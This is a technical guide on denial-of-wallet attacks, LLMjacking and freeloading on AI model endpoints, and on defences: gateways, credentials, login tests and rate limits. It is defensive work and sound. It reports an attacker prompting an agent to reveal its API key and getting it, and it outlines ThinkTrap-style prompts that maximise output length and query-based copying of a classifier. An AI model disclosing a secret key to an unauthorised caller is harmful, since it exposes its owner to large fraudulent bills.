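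| Assumed use | Output tokens per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 requests a second, 1,000 tokens each | 1.728 billion | $17,280 |
| 1 request a second, 1,000 tokens each | 86.4 million | $864 |
| 1 request a second, capped at 300 tokens | 25.9 million | $259 |

The cost depends as much on the price per token as on the traffic. The eight models tested in *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cost between $0.02 and $10 per million output tokens in June 2025. At the lowest price, the flood in the top row would cost about $35 a day.

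Input can cost more than output once the owner has capped the length of answers. If each request includes 2,000 tokens of instructions and earlier conversation, at $2 per million tokens, one request a second adds $346 a day to the $259. Prompt caching can remove much of that cost, but only for the opening text that all requests share. A stranger who pastes a different 50,000-token document into each request costs the company 10 cents per request for input alone.

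The output figure has to include reasoning tokens, so the company should take it from the provider's usage records.

### Paying for hardware

An owner who rents a graphics processor for $3 an hour pays $72 a day whether anyone uses it or not. Strangers add nothing to that bill, but they take capacity away from real users. If the processor can generate 1,000 tokens a second in total, it can complete an average of one 1,000-token answer per second. If 20 requests for answers of that length arrive every second, the queue grows by 19 a second. After an hour it contains 68,400 requests, and a customer who joins then would wait 19 hours.

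Many hosting services prevent this by starting more copies of the model when demand rises. Twenty copies would keep up with the flood and cost $1,440 a day. Customers would notice nothing to complain about, so the owner might not find out until the invoice arrived. The owner can limit the bill by setting a maximum number of copies, but an attack too large for those copies to handle would then cause an outage.

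Some services also switch off the last copy when nobody is using it, so strangers can raise the bill just by keeping it on. Suppose the machine stops after 15 idle minutes and real customers need it for three hours a day, which costs $9. Someone could keep it running around the clock, and raise the daily cost to $72, by sending one short request every 14 minutes. That is about 103 requests a day, which hardly any rate limit would catch.

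For the lender's cheap classifier, the main cost is handling web requests. The hosting company Vercel charges about $2 per million requests, so 20 requests a second would cost about $3.46 a day.

### Cheap requests and costly answers

Denial of wallet means harming a service's owner by running up costs, with or without causing an outage. It works because sending a request costs the caller far less than answering it costs the owner. The caller doesn't have to mean any harm, since someone who only wants free answers creates the same bill.

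According to Vercel, a single prompt to an agent on a leading model can cost $2, a million times the charge for the web request that carries it. That is an extreme case, but even a 1,000-token answer at $10 per million tokens costs one cent, 5,000 times as much as the request.

Vercel also describes an attack on its own public chat endpoint, which answers questions about its documentation. On April 12, 2026, traffic rose to about ten times the normal volume and peaked at 1,300 requests a minute, or about 22 a second. The table's figure of 20 a second is therefore realistic for the peak of an attack. The requests came through residential proxies, which route traffic through ordinary home connections and hide the sender's address. Answering requests at the peak rate would have cost over $10,000 a day, or about half a cent per request.

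Vercel didn't pay that amount, because its bot detection blocked the traffic. Vercel also sells that bot detection, so it has a commercial interest in telling this story. The daily figure assumes that the peak lasted all day. Vercel counted hundreds of thousands of bot requests over two days, which would have cost a few thousand dollars in total at half a cent each.

A caller can also try to make each answer as long as possible. Li and colleagues searched for 20-token prompts that would make a model keep writing, and compared them with four older kinds of attack. With answers capped at 4,096 tokens, their prompts produced the longest output on seven of the eight models. On the eighth, Llama 3.2, an older attack did better when the researchers limited the search to very few tokens. Finding a prompt took at most 100,000 output tokens, which would cost $1 at $10 per million. The attack also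 worked on models that don't reason before they answer.

They then attacked a server of their own with 16 AI processors. Five of these requests a minute made responses up to 100 times slower, cut the server's output to as little as 1% of normal, and in some cases made the service fail completely. Li and colleagues give ten requests a minute as a typical limit on commercial services, so an attacker could do this without exceeding it.

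Such a slow attack is less of a risk to an owner who pays by the token, provided the length of answers is capped. Five requests a minute is 7,200 a day. If each answer stops at 4,096 tokens, a day's answers cost about $295 at $10 per million tokens. With a cap of 100,000 tokens, they could cost $7,200.

### The $46,000 day

The most widely repeated figures for LLMjacking come from Sysdig, whose researchers coined the term in 2024 after watching attackers use stolen cloud credentials to reach Anthropic's Claude models. They wrote that an undiscovered attack could cost the victim over $46,000 a day.

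Nobody had received such a bill. Sysdig calculated it as a worst case from the limits on Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. A customer could process up to 500,000 tokens a minute with Claude 2, and the average of the input and output prices was $0.016 per 1,000 tokens. An attacker who stayed at that ceiling all day in four of Amazon's regions would use

$$500 \times 0.016 \times 60 \times 24 \times 4 = 46{,}080 \text{ dollars' worth.}$$

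Taking the average price assumes that the attacker's prompts and the model's answers have the same total length. At the same ceiling, the cost is $23,040 if usage is almost all input and $69,120 if it is almost all output.

Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (September 2024) raised the estimate to over $100,000 a day for Claude 3 Opus, a more expensive model. It also reported that attackers using the credentials Sysdig was monitoring sent hundreds of requests on most days, with exceptions such as 61,000 requests in three hours on July 11. At the earlier average price, even 500 requests of 10,000 tokens each would have cost only $80.

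Other publications repeated the totals without the assumptions behind them. ADMIN Magazine's *Sysdig Report Highlights LLMjacking and Other Security Threats* presented the estimates as real losses, reporting that daily costs to victims had roughly doubled from $46,000 to more than $100,000. Truesec's *LLMjacking Is a New Cyber Threat* still gives $100,000 a day for "a newer AI model such as Claude Opus 3.0", though that model was already in use when Sysdig made the estimate.

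The calculation is sound, and owners can repeat it with their own account's limits and prices to find the most that strangers could spend in a day.

### Bills from 2026

Real bills have since reached the same size. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, saw individual cases with fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. At some organizations, the total reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access. Smith's *AI Token Jacking* describes a case of nearly $1 million from Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks.

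A break-in at one company can produce bills for many others. In November 2026 the hosting company Railway disclosed that attackers had used an unknown flaw in its build system to steal customers' AI keys and cloud credentials (TechRadar, *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*). Both that article and eSecurity Planet's *Railway Breach Leads to $740,000 in Fraudulent AI Charges* (2026) put the total charges at $740,000.

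These cases all began with stolen credentials. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes one that began with an open endpoint. In March 2026 one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine, behind a Google login. A bug in the researcher's AI-written app silently disabled the login, and the machine stayed open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for its API key and got it. Over the next three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 of credits.

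METR lost no money because the model's developer had given it the credits for free. That was also one reason nobody noticed sooner, since there was no bill to watch and no way to set a spending limit on the key. METR's staff were also accustomed to heavy use and odd errors. The open machine would have been a small problem if the agent had not had a valuable key.

Small businesses have been less lucky. Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, and Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* describe three developers in Mexico who normally paid Google $180 a month and were charged $82,314 after their key was stolen. Other victims had Google Maps keys, which website owners commonly put in their pages, where anyone can read them. *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a post on Google's developer forum about a family tyre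 shop in Brazil, blames a permissions change that let such a key call Gemini without warning. *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation* makes the same complaint about a key from 2018. A customer in The Register's *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* was charged for video and images he had never requested, although he said he had spending caps in place.

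| Victim | Unauthorized use | Who bore the cost, as last reported |
|---|---|---|
| METR | About $600,000 in three weeks | The developer that had granted the credits |
| Developers in Mexico | $82,314 in 48 hours | Google had offered no reduction |
| Owner of the 2018 Maps key | About $19,000 | Undecided after two months |
| Tyre shop in Brazil | About $14,000 | The family had asked for a refund |
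| The Register's Google customer | $10,138, about half of it in five minutes | Google had refused a refund |

Victims reported most of these amounts themselves, and people are more likely to post about a shocking bill than a small one. We therefore can't tell from these cases what a typical victim pays or how often providers give refunds. A provider may refuse a refund or take months to decide, as these cases show, so an owner shouldn't count on one.

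Stolen-key bills are also a poor guide to what an open chat page would cost. A thief with a key can usually pick any model the account can use, including expensive video models, and request answers of any length. A visitor to the software company's page can use only the model behind it, unless the gateway lets callers choose. The bills are a realistic warning for an endpoint that forwards any model name or, like METR's, can be prompted to reveal its key.

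The total depends on the daily rate and how long the use continues. The tyre shop's billing data took ten hours to appear, and in that time the flood that costs $17,280 a day would cost $7,200. The capped trickle, at about $259 a day, would cost slightly more, $7,776, if nobody noticed it for 30 days.

### Free chat products turned into APIs

Some freeloaders write programs that make a free, intentionally public chat product behave like a paid API, which requires neither a stolen key nor a misconfigured server. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 513 open-source projects on GitHub that do this with 64 services.

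One of the smaller targets, the customer-support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, deserves the software company's attention. A coding assistant called Chipotlai Max gets its answers from this chatbot. An adapter translates the assistant's requests into the form the chatbot expects and translates the answers back. According to Vercel, the project openly asks for help doing the same to Home Depot, Lowe's, Target and Starbucks.

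Coding requests cost far more than the questions a support bot is meant to answer. Suppose a customer's question makes the model read 2,000 tokens and write 300, while a coding request makes it read 50,000 and write 1,000. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the question costs 0.7 cents and the coding request costs 11 cents. A programmer who sends 200 such requests a day would cost as much as about 3,100 customers who ask one question each.

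Most of these projects don't need a browser. Hou, Wang and colleagues traced 1,588 routes to a model through the projects' code, and 83.2% of them copy the web request that the product's own page or app would send. On 19.1% of the routes, the program can choose or switch between several accounts so that each stays within its free allowance. Just over half of the projects use the web version of at least one of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen or ChatGPT.

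Of the 513 projects, 93.0% date from 2026. GitHub users created 41 of them in July, 78 in August, 91 in September and 84 in October. The growth is probably real, but the percentage may exaggerate it because a search in November 2026 couldn't find older projects that their owners or GitHub had already deleted. The researchers also checked 100 of the roughly 4,500 projects they had rejected and found two that should have been included. At that rate, about 90 projects would be missing.

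The study counts code and doesn't measure how many requests anyone sent or how much money the services lost. Many of the projects may have hardly any users. The median project had one star, which GitHub users give to projects that interest them, and ten projects had 89.0% of all the stars. Of the 199 projects old enough to follow for three full months after the month they were created, 55.3% had no further changes in those three months.

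Of the 62 services whose terms Hou, Wang and colleagues could read, 58 explicitly prohibit at least one of the practices involved in this sort of use, such as automated access, sharing accounts or passing the service on to others. Such terms give a company grounds to close an account, but they are little help against a caller who has no account.

### Where OWASP ranks the risk

The 2026 edition of OWASP's ten main risks for applications built on language models, published on August 4, moved "unbounded consumption" from tenth place to sixth. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes this risk as allowing excessive and uncontrolled use of a model, which lets attackers disrupt the service, cause unsustainable costs or copy the model.

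The ranking depends heavily on the judgement of security practitioners, which OWASP compared with records of real incidents. Practitioners put prompt injection (input that changes a model's behaviour in ways its developer didn't intend) first, but it would not have made the list based on the number of recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks become public.

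OWASP attributes the rise of unbounded consumption to the resources and costs needed to deal with it. The new position is therefore evidence that practitioners worry about the problem more than before, but it doesn't show how likely a large bill is. The category also combines three different harms, and for the lender, having its model copied matters much more than the cost of the requests.

In the full order given by SC Media, sensitive information disclosure is second and excessive agency is third. Excessive agency means giving a model more permissions or freedom to act than it needs. The other two risks above unbounded consumption are supply-chain risks and poisoned data. Most of the higher-ranked risks are small for a chat page with no tools and no private data, so its owner could reasonably rank cost first.

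### Costs beyond the bill

Strangers can cause an outage even when somebody else runs the hardware. Sysdig notes that attackers who use up an account's quota also prevent its owner from using the models. If strangers use up the software company's per-minute token limit at OpenAI, customers on the chat page get error messages. The company may not recognize the cause, because the same errors appear on any busy day. At METR, staff were so used to rate-limit errors that they didn't treat them as a warning.

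The provider may also suspend the account. In *Urgent Request for Remediation and Compensation Plan*, a victim reports $1,900 in unauthorized charges and says Google suspended the project for abusive activity that looked like hijacking. For a company whose product depends on the model, several days without it could easily cost more than $1,900.

Owners may also be blamed for what strangers generate. About 95% of the prompts that Sysdig analysed in 2024 were for role-play, much of it sexual. Based on details in the prompts, Sysdig found that one user appeared to be a student in Russia, where Amazon had restricted access to its services. Requests like these appear under the victim's account, and the victim may need a record of them to show that somebody else was responsible. Some attackers had switched off the logging of prompts and answers, leaving only records of which model they had called.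 Strangers can't normally switch off logging through an open endpoint, but many owners never turn it on.

Even a victim who owes nothing has to investigate. After an attacker stole its free credits, METR revoked all of the researcher's access, copied the cloud machine and the researcher's laptop for examination, wiped the laptop and replaced every credential on the cloud machine. It also had outside consultants check that the attacker had taken nothing else.

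## Requiring callers to identify themselves

METR's researcher had put a login in front of the machine that lost about $600,000 of credits, but a bug disabled the login. An owner should therefore rely on a login for as few endpoints as possible, first removing public access wherever no outsider needs it. The owner can then put a gateway in front of the remaining endpoints, choose a credential for each kind of caller and decide what each caller may do.

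### Closing the public path

Many model servers have only one legitimate caller, such as the company's own website. If both run on the same machine, the model server can listen on 127.0.0.1. If they run on different machines, it can listen on a private network address and accept connections only from the website's machine.

Staff who need the model from home can use a virtual private network (VPN), which connects their laptop to the private network after a login. For one or two people, an SSH tunnel is simpler. The command `ssh -L 11434:localhost:11434 user@server` makes a remote Ollama server available on the user's laptop, so Ollama doesn't have to accept outside connections.

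A private network keeps strangers out but doesn't identify anyone inside it. An infected laptop on the office network can call the model as easily as the website can. Servers that split a large model across several machines are especially exposed. According to vLLM's documentation, these machines exchange unencrypted messages, and PyTorch, the software underneath, accepts connections from anywhere without checks. Even when vLLM runs on one machine, PyTorch may open a port on all of that machine's addresses, so the firewall should block every port except the one callers need.

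Public services also need to be separate from internal ones. In May 2026, METR came under sustained attack from people apparently looking for access to advanced models. Around the same time, its public page for reading test transcripts accidentally let visitors query a database. The queries returned only public data by default, but a bug let visitors reach unpublished results, including some from sensitive models that shouldn't have been in that database. An outside researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that the attackers had used it. METR now runs its public applications in an environment separate from its internal systems, so a similar mistake should expose much less.

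### Making the gateway the only way in

If outsiders need the endpoint, the gateway should check their credentials and the model server should accept connections only from the gateway. AulendurForge's *Security Posture* describes a small gateway for vLLM that gives callers separate permissions for chat, text completion and embeddings. The gateway calls vLLM with its own key, so someone who bypasses the gateway can't use a caller's leaked key.

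The gateway usually identifies the caller to the model server by adding a header, such as `X-Caller: broker-17`. It must first delete any header of that name from the incoming request, or one broker could pose as another by sending a header with the other's number.

### Four kinds of credential

**API keys.** The lender creates a long random key for a broker, shows it once and stores only its hash, a fingerprint that can't be turned back into the key. The broker's program sends the key with every request, and the gateway hashes it and looks up the hash. Anyone who copies the key from a log or a laptop can use it from anywhere, unless the lender has restricted it to the broker's network addresses. The lender can revoke a key by deleting its hash. Each of the broker's programs should have its own key, so that revoking one doesn't stop the others.

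**OAuth 2.0 access tokens.** OAuth 2.0 is a standard for issuing temporary credentials. When one program calls another, it works like this:

1. The broker's program proves its identity to an authorization server, which the lender runs or rents.
2. The authorization server returns a signed access token that names the broker, the service it is for, the permitted actions and an expiry time, perhaps 15 minutes away.
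3. The program sends the access token with each request for a prediction.
4. The gateway checks the signature, the expiry time, the service and the permitted actions, and refuses the request if any of them is wrong.

In *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, published by the internet's main standards body, Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues recommend that an access token carry the fewest permissions its task needs and, if possible, work at only one service. Otherwise, someone who broke into the lender's document-upload service could take the access tokens that brokers send there and use them on the classifier. They also recommend that a program sign its request for an access token with a private key. The authorization server then needs only the matching public key, which a thief couldn't use to impersonate the program.

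People instead log in by entering their password on the authorization server's own page, and the application receives a one-time code, which it exchanges for an access token. Lodderstedt and colleagues forbid an older method in which the application collects the password itself. As the IETF's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2025) explains, such an application has to store the password, and the user can revoke its access only by changing the password, which also cuts off every other application that uses it.

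An access token's short lifetime limits the damage from theft. At the earlier flood example's rate of $17,280 a day, a stolen access token could cost at most $180 in 15 minutes, whereas a stolen API key that nobody revoked for three weeks could cost about $363,000. The short lifetime doesn't help if the thief also has the private key from the first step, because the thief can then request new access tokens indefinitely.

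WorkOS, which sells login software, recommends being able to revoke an access token immediately. That works only if the gateway checks each token with the authorization server or against a list of revoked tokens. A gateway that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept a revoked token until it expires. Most owners can accept this delay if tokens last 15 minutes.

An owner can also make a copied access token useless by tying it to a private key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Lodderstedt et al., 2023) describes one way to do this. The calling program signs a short statement about each request, and the gateway checks that the signature matches the key named in the token. Someone who finds the token in a log can't produce the signature without the private key.

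**Mutual TLS** requires both the server and the caller to identify themselves with certificates. In ordinary TLS, the encryption behind `https`, only the server presents a certificate and proves that it has the matching private key. With mutual TLS, the gateway also checks that the caller has the matching key and that a trusted authority issued the caller's certificate. The private key never crosses the network, so a thief has to copy it from the caller's machine, and special hardware can make that very difficult. The lender revokes a certificate by removing it from the list of permitted callers. Issuing and renewing certificates is reasonable work for ten brokers but not for ten thousand website visitors.

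**Cloud identity permissions.** If the caller runs on a cloud platform, the platform can confirm its identity. On Google's Cloud Run, the calling program gets an identity token (a short-lived credential like an access token) from the platform, issued for the service it is calling. Cloud Run then checks whether the program's account has the invoker role. On Amazon's Lambda, with the authentication type `AWS_IAM`, the program signs each request with a temporary secret, and Amazon checks the signature and the account's permissions. Neither method requires storing a permanent key, and removing the permission usually stops the caller within minutes.

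The weak point is the internal address, often 169.254.169.254, where programs collect these temporary credentials. vLLM can fetch an image from a web address supplied by the caller, and its documentation warns that a malicious caller could supply an internal address instead. Owners should restrict vLLM's fetches to a list of permitted domains and turn off redirects, which could otherwise lead from a permitted domain to an internal address.

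| Credential | What a thief needs | How long it works for the thief | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | A copy of the key or of one request | Until somebody revokes it | A few known programs with modest permissions |
| Access token | A copy of the access token | Usually minutes to an hour | Many callers, people who log in, detailed permissions |
| Access token tied to a private key | The access token and the private key | Until it expires, or longer if the same key can obtain new ones | Sensitive services |
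| Mutual TLS | The caller's private key | Until the certificate expires or the owner revokes it | A small number of business partners |
| Cloud identity | Control of the calling program, or its temporary credentials | As long as the control lasts, or until the credentials expire | Programs on the same cloud platform |

Access tokens are probably the best choice for the lender's brokers, and the lender's own website should use a cloud identity. An owner with two known callers can reasonably start with API keys. Whichever credential they choose, owners should use maintained software instead of writing their own checks. New attacks on OAuth continue to appear, and *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2025), already in draft by June 2025, adds to the OAuth security advice.

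### Checking the route and the record

After identifying the caller, the gateway has to check whether that caller may use the requested route. The broker, for example, may request predictions but not change the model. A program somewhere between the gateway and the database also has to check whether the caller may see the requested record. The gateway often can't do this second check because it doesn't have the data on which customers belong to which broker.

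Forgetting to check whether a caller may access a particular record is a common mistake. It is first on OWASP's 2023 list of API risks, under the name "broken object level authorization". Suppose broker 17 has a valid credential and permission to request predictions, but asks about customer 5012, who belongs to broker 22. The lender's server should search only broker 17's customers. It will find no match and can give the same "not found" reply as for a number that doesn't exist, because "not allowed" would confirm that customer 5012 exists.

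Model servers can mix up callers in less obvious ways. vLLM lets a caller attach an identifier to an image so that the server can recognize the image later and skip processing it again. If two callers use the same identifier for different images, vLLM treats the second image as the first. A caller who deliberately reuses someone else's identifier receives an answer based on that person's image. vLLM's documentation says the program doesn't isolate customers from one another, and recommends either running a separate copy for each customer or using a gateway that keeps their identifiers apart. The gateway can do this by adding a different secret prefix to each caller's identifiers.

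### Public web pages that call a model

The software company's chat page can't contain any of these credentials, because visitors could copy them. The page has to send questions to the company's own server, as Google's documentation for Gemini also advises, and that server has to decide which requests deserve an answer:

1. When a visitor opens the chat, the page runs a bot check, which looks for signs of automation in the browser and produces a proof.
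2. The server verifies the proof and gives the browser a session cookie that expires after, say, 30 minutes.
3. The browser sends the visitor's question with the cookie. The server accepts only the text of the question, and rejects any attempt to choose the model, the system prompt or the length of the answer.
4. The server adds the system prompt, calls OpenAI with its own key and returns only the text of the reply.

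The server has to verify the proof itself, because a script can call the endpoint without loading the page that runs the checks. It also can't rely on the `Origin` header, which browsers set to the website a request came from, because a script can set it to anything.

A session doesn't identify a visitor. Someone can solve the bot check once in a real browser and then reuse the cookie in a script until it expires, or pay a service to solve the checks. Limiting the chat to a narrow task is therefore an important part of the defence. If it answers only questions about the company's product, in at most 300 tokens, few people will bother to build a coding assistant on it. The system prompt alone can't enforce this, but a small, cheap model can reject unrelated questions before they reach the expensive one.

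An API key can run up an unexpected bill even when it is well hidden. *I spent $200 a month to SEO-poison Google search results* (Yue, 2026) describes an imitation news site that used Gemini to write each page when a visitor opened it. The browser called Yue's server, which then called Gemini, so visitors never saw the key. Yue still got a bill of about $600. According to the server logs, all the traffic came from a single address belonging to Google's web crawler, which never ran out of pages to visit because every page had new links.

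A bot check might not have stopped this, because many such checks deliberately let search engines through. Calling the model only after a visitor clicked a button would have been safer, since crawlers mostly follow links. A `robots.txt` file disallowing crawlers would probably have stopped Google's crawler too, although malicious scripts ignore such files.

### When Google's public keys opened Gemini

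For more than a decade, Google told developers that some of its API keys weren't secret. It instructed website owners using Google Maps to paste the key into their pages, and it wrote in the security checklist for Firebase, its app-building platform, that API keys are not secrets. This was reasonable at the time because the keys mainly identified which project to bill.

Then Google released Gemini and let it accept keys in the same format. Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, explains how this could turn an old Maps key into a way to use Gemini:

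1. A developer created a key for Maps and put it in a web page, as Google instructed.
2. Later, perhaps years later, a colleague turned on Gemini for the same project.
3. The old key now worked for Gemini as well, and Google didn't warn anyone.

A stranger who copied the key could run up the project's Gemini bill and read files that the owner had uploaded to Gemini. The owner could have prevented this by restricting the key to Maps, but new keys were unrestricted by default. Restricting the key to the owner's website would have protected it less, since a script can fake the name of the website it is calling from.

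Leon works for Truffle Security, which makes a scanner for leaked keys. The company searched an archive of public web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 live keys that gave access to Gemini. Their owners included banks, security companies and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been on a public product page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. The count is probably well below the true number of exposed keys, because the archive covers only part of the web and no mobile apps. It also doesn't show how many of the keys were misused.

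Truffle Security reported the problem to Google on November 21, 2025, and Google replied four days later that the behaviour was intended. After Truffle Security sent examples from Google's own websites, Google reclassified the report as a bug on December 2 and asked for the full list of keys. By December 12 it was blocking exposed keys from Gemini and had promised to fix the underlying cause. The report became public on February 26, 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI*.

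Google's first reply was narrowly correct, because an unrestricted key is supposed to work for every service in its project. But a developer who followed the Maps instructions had no reason to expect that a published key would later open a private service. The bills received by the Brazilian tyre shop and the owner of the 2018 Maps key show how expensive that could be.

Google made the repair in stages. On May 7, 2026, Gemini began blocking unrestricted keys that had long been unused, and on June 19 it began blocking all unrestricted keys. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) reports that Google also planned to end support for its standard keys in September. The replacements, which Google calls auth keys, each belong to a specific service account and work only for Gemini by default. Unlike standard keys, which Google's documentation says "don't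 identify a caller", auth keys identify the caller.

This should stop a Maps key from becoming a Gemini key by accident. But an auth key in a web page is still public, and a stranger can use it until Google detects the leak or the owner revokes it. Owners of older projects should check whether Gemini is enabled, then replace any key that can access it and has ever appeared in a web page, app or code repository.

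### How a login can miss part of the service

vLLM's API key setting leaves more open than the routes for the software version and the server's load. Six routes outside the protected paths (`/v1`, `/v2`, `/inference` and `/cohere`) run a model. One of them, `/invocations`, gives access to the same functions as the protected chat route. Depending on the setup, strangers may also be able to pause the server, cancel other people's requests or replace the model's weights. The documentation for an older vLLM release lists only `/v1` as protected, so owners need to read the page for the version they run. Routes added by a plugin may have no protection at all.

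vLLM can also open a second port for gRPC, another way for programs to call each other. That port has no login or encryption, and anyone who reaches it can run the model or shut it down. It is off by default. An owner who turns it on for one internal program should check the firewall immediately, since it listens on the same address as the main server.

Test deployments often have weaker protection than the real service, even when they contain the same key. An obscure address doesn't hide them. METR suspects that its attacker found the researcher's machine by searching a public list of new websites for names related to language models or agents.

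Code repositories are another common source of leaks. Deleting a key from a file doesn't remove it from the repository's history, where anyone with a copy can still find it, so the owner has to replace the key. Google's checklist for leaked keys advises creating a new key, updating the application and disabling the old key only after the new one works. That order avoids an outage and makes sense if nobody seems to be using the leaked key. During a theft that costs $17,280 a day, or $12 a minute, most small companies should disable the key first.

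### Testing the login

The owner should test each route with several kinds of credential, from an outside network.

| Request | Expected reply | What a prediction would mean |
|---|---|---|
| No credential | 401 | The route is open |
| Invented key | 401, or 403 on some servers | The gateway checks only that some key is present |
| Expired access token | 401 | The gateway ignores the expiry time |
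| Revoked key | 401 | The gateway is still using a stored copy of its key list |
| Valid access token for a different service | 401 | The gateway checks the signature but not the intended service |
| Valid credential without permission for this route | 403 | Any known caller can do anything |
| Valid credential, another broker's customer | 404 | Nobody checks who may see which record |
| No credential, with the login service switched off | 401 or 503 | The login fails open |
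| Valid credential with the right permissions | 200 and a real prediction | The service works, so the refusals above mean something |

The last row matters because a server that refuses every request would pass all the other tests. To get an expired access token for testing, the owner can save an ordinary one and wait for it to expire.

Servers don't all reject requests with the same status code. In Red Hat's *Configuring API key authentication*, which covers a server based on vLLM, a request with no key gets a 401 and one with an invalid key gets a 403. A test that expects a 401 in both cases would wrongly report a fault. Whether the model ran matters more than the code, and the owner can check that in the server's logs.

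The row with the login service switched off recreates the failure at METR, where the application kept working after its login had failed. Owners should try it on a test copy first. They should run all the checks in the table on every port and on the server's bare address, and repeat them after each upgrade. An hourly automatic test would have found METR's open machine on the first day.

### Should local model servers come with a login?

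Ollama has no login, and the thousands of open servers found in the scans are the best argument for adding one. If Ollama had required a key, most of those servers would have rejected anonymous requests.

The argument against a built-in login is that most people run Ollama only on their own computer, where a login adds little protection. They would have to copy a key into every editor, chat window and script that uses the model. Beginners might publish the key, or switch the login off after the first error and forget to turn it back on. A built-in login can also give owners false confidence, as with vLLM's, which protects only some routes. On this view, a model server should run models and leave access control to a dedicated gateway.

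PyTorch's developers give performance as another reason for having no authorization in their software for connecting machines. That is reasonable for machines that exchange messages constantly while running a model, but not for a chat request, where checking a key takes a tiny fraction of the time spent generating the answer.

One compromise is to require a key only when the server listens on an address other than 127.0.0.1. Ordinary users would notice no change, but every Docker user would need a key, including those who were never at risk, because Ollama's official image has to listen on 0.0.0.0 even if the owner publishes the port only locally.

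Jupyter, a program for running code in a browser, has dealt with this since 2016 by creating a random key when it starts and printing a link that contains the key. Most users just click the link. Ollama could do something similar whenever it listens beyond the local machine, with a separate setting to turn the check off. Preventing most accidental exposures seems worth some inconvenience for Docker users. For now, owners have to add the login themselves.

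### What identification can't prevent

A login can't stop a legitimate caller from misusing the service. A broker's credential doesn't show whether the requests are real applications or queries meant to copy the classifier. Techzine, citing Google's threat researchers, reports that campaigns to copy the behaviour of Google's models sometimes use more than 100 million prompts. Requiring accounts doesn't prevent copying on this scale, because a copier can open many of them. Split across 1,000 accounts over three months, 100 million prompts come to about 1,100 per account per day, which could pass for a busy customer's traffic.

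Accounts at least give the owner somebody to block or sue. They also let the owner see when 1,000 customers who signed up in the same week are all asking similar questions.

A stolen credential is harder to deal with because the requests appear to come from an honest customer. A second login step, such as a code on a phone, protects the login but not the session that follows. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes cases in which attackers stole credentials and also hijacked sessions. A session begins after the login succeeds, so whoever takes it over doesn't need the password or the code.

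Revoking the credential may not be enough either. METR's attacker also added an SSH key to the researcher's machine, which would have let them return and steal the replacement API key. Tying access tokens to a private key doesn't stop an attacker who controls the broker's computer, because they can sign requests there. The lender's gateway would receive a valid signature from the usual address, and only a change in the broker's behaviour, such as 5,000 applications on a Sunday night, would suggest that someone else was sending the requests.

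## Limiting use, spotting abuse and responding to it

Requiring a login lets the gateway count each caller's requests, so the owner can limit how much each caller uses. These limits work well against large bills but poorly against attacks that need only a few requests.

### The token bucket

A common way to limit requests is the token bucket, which Anthropic's *Rate limits* names as the method for the Claude API. The "tokens" here are permits and have nothing to do with text tokens or access tokens. Each caller has a bucket that holds up to $B$ permits and gains $r$ new ones per second until it is full. A request uses up one permit, and the gateway refuses requests while the bucket is empty. In a period of $T$ seconds, a caller can therefore make at most

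$$B + rT$$

requests. With $B = 20$ and $r = 1$, a caller can send 20 requests at once and then one a second, or 3,620 in an hour.

A counter that resets every hour is simpler but allows much larger bursts than the bucket, which never lets through more than 20 requests at once. If the counter allows 3,600 requests an hour, a caller can send 3,600 just before the reset and another 3,600 just after it.

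The formula applies to each caller separately. Someone with 100 accounts can send 362,000 requests in that hour.

### Why counting requests isn't enough

Every request to the lender's classifier costs about the same, so limiting requests also limits cost. Requests to a language model can differ enormously in cost. In the earlier example, the customer's question cost 0.7 cents and the coding request 11 cents, yet each uses one permit. Li and colleagues crippled a test server with five requests a minute.

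Providers therefore combine several limits. Mistral AI's *Usage limits* lists requests per second, text tokens per minute, text tokens per month and a monthly spending limit. Anthropic's lowest published set of standard limits allows an organization 4,000 requests but only 100,000 output tokens a minute for Claude Fable 5 and its successors. At 300 tokens per answer, the organization reaches the output limit after 333 answers, long before it reaches the request limit.

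All of the software company's visitors share its limits at the provider, so the company needs its own limits at the gateway:

- **Input length.** The gateway should reject a question of more than, say, 1,000 tokens before it reaches the model.
- **Output length.** A cap of 300 tokens limits the cost of the answer, as long as it includes any reasoning tokens.
- **Simultaneous requests.** If each answer takes a minute, a caller who sends one request a second keeps about 60 running at once. One at a time is enough for a person using a chat page.
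- **Text tokens per day.** A second bucket can hold text tokens instead of requests, so that a long request uses up more of it than a short one.
- **Total use by all callers.** This is the only limit that still works when one person has a thousand accounts.

An answer's length is unknown until it is finished. The gateway can reserve the maximum length from the caller's quota when the request arrives and return the unused part afterwards. If it counts only finished answers, a caller can start a hundred long requests before the first one is counted.

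Once anonymous callers have used up the limit on total use, real customers can't get answers either. Reserving part of that limit for callers who log in reduces the damage.

### How long each attack takes

The table shows how the bucket above, which starts with 20 permits and gains one each second, would affect the attacks from earlier sections. The last row uses a limit of 10,000 text tokens a minute per account instead.

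| Attack | Amount needed | Time with one account | Time with 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing whether one person's record was in the training data | 1 query | None | None |
| Finding the lender's secret debt limit | 10 queries | None | None |
| Copying the loan classifier from exact scores | 51 queries | 31 seconds | None |
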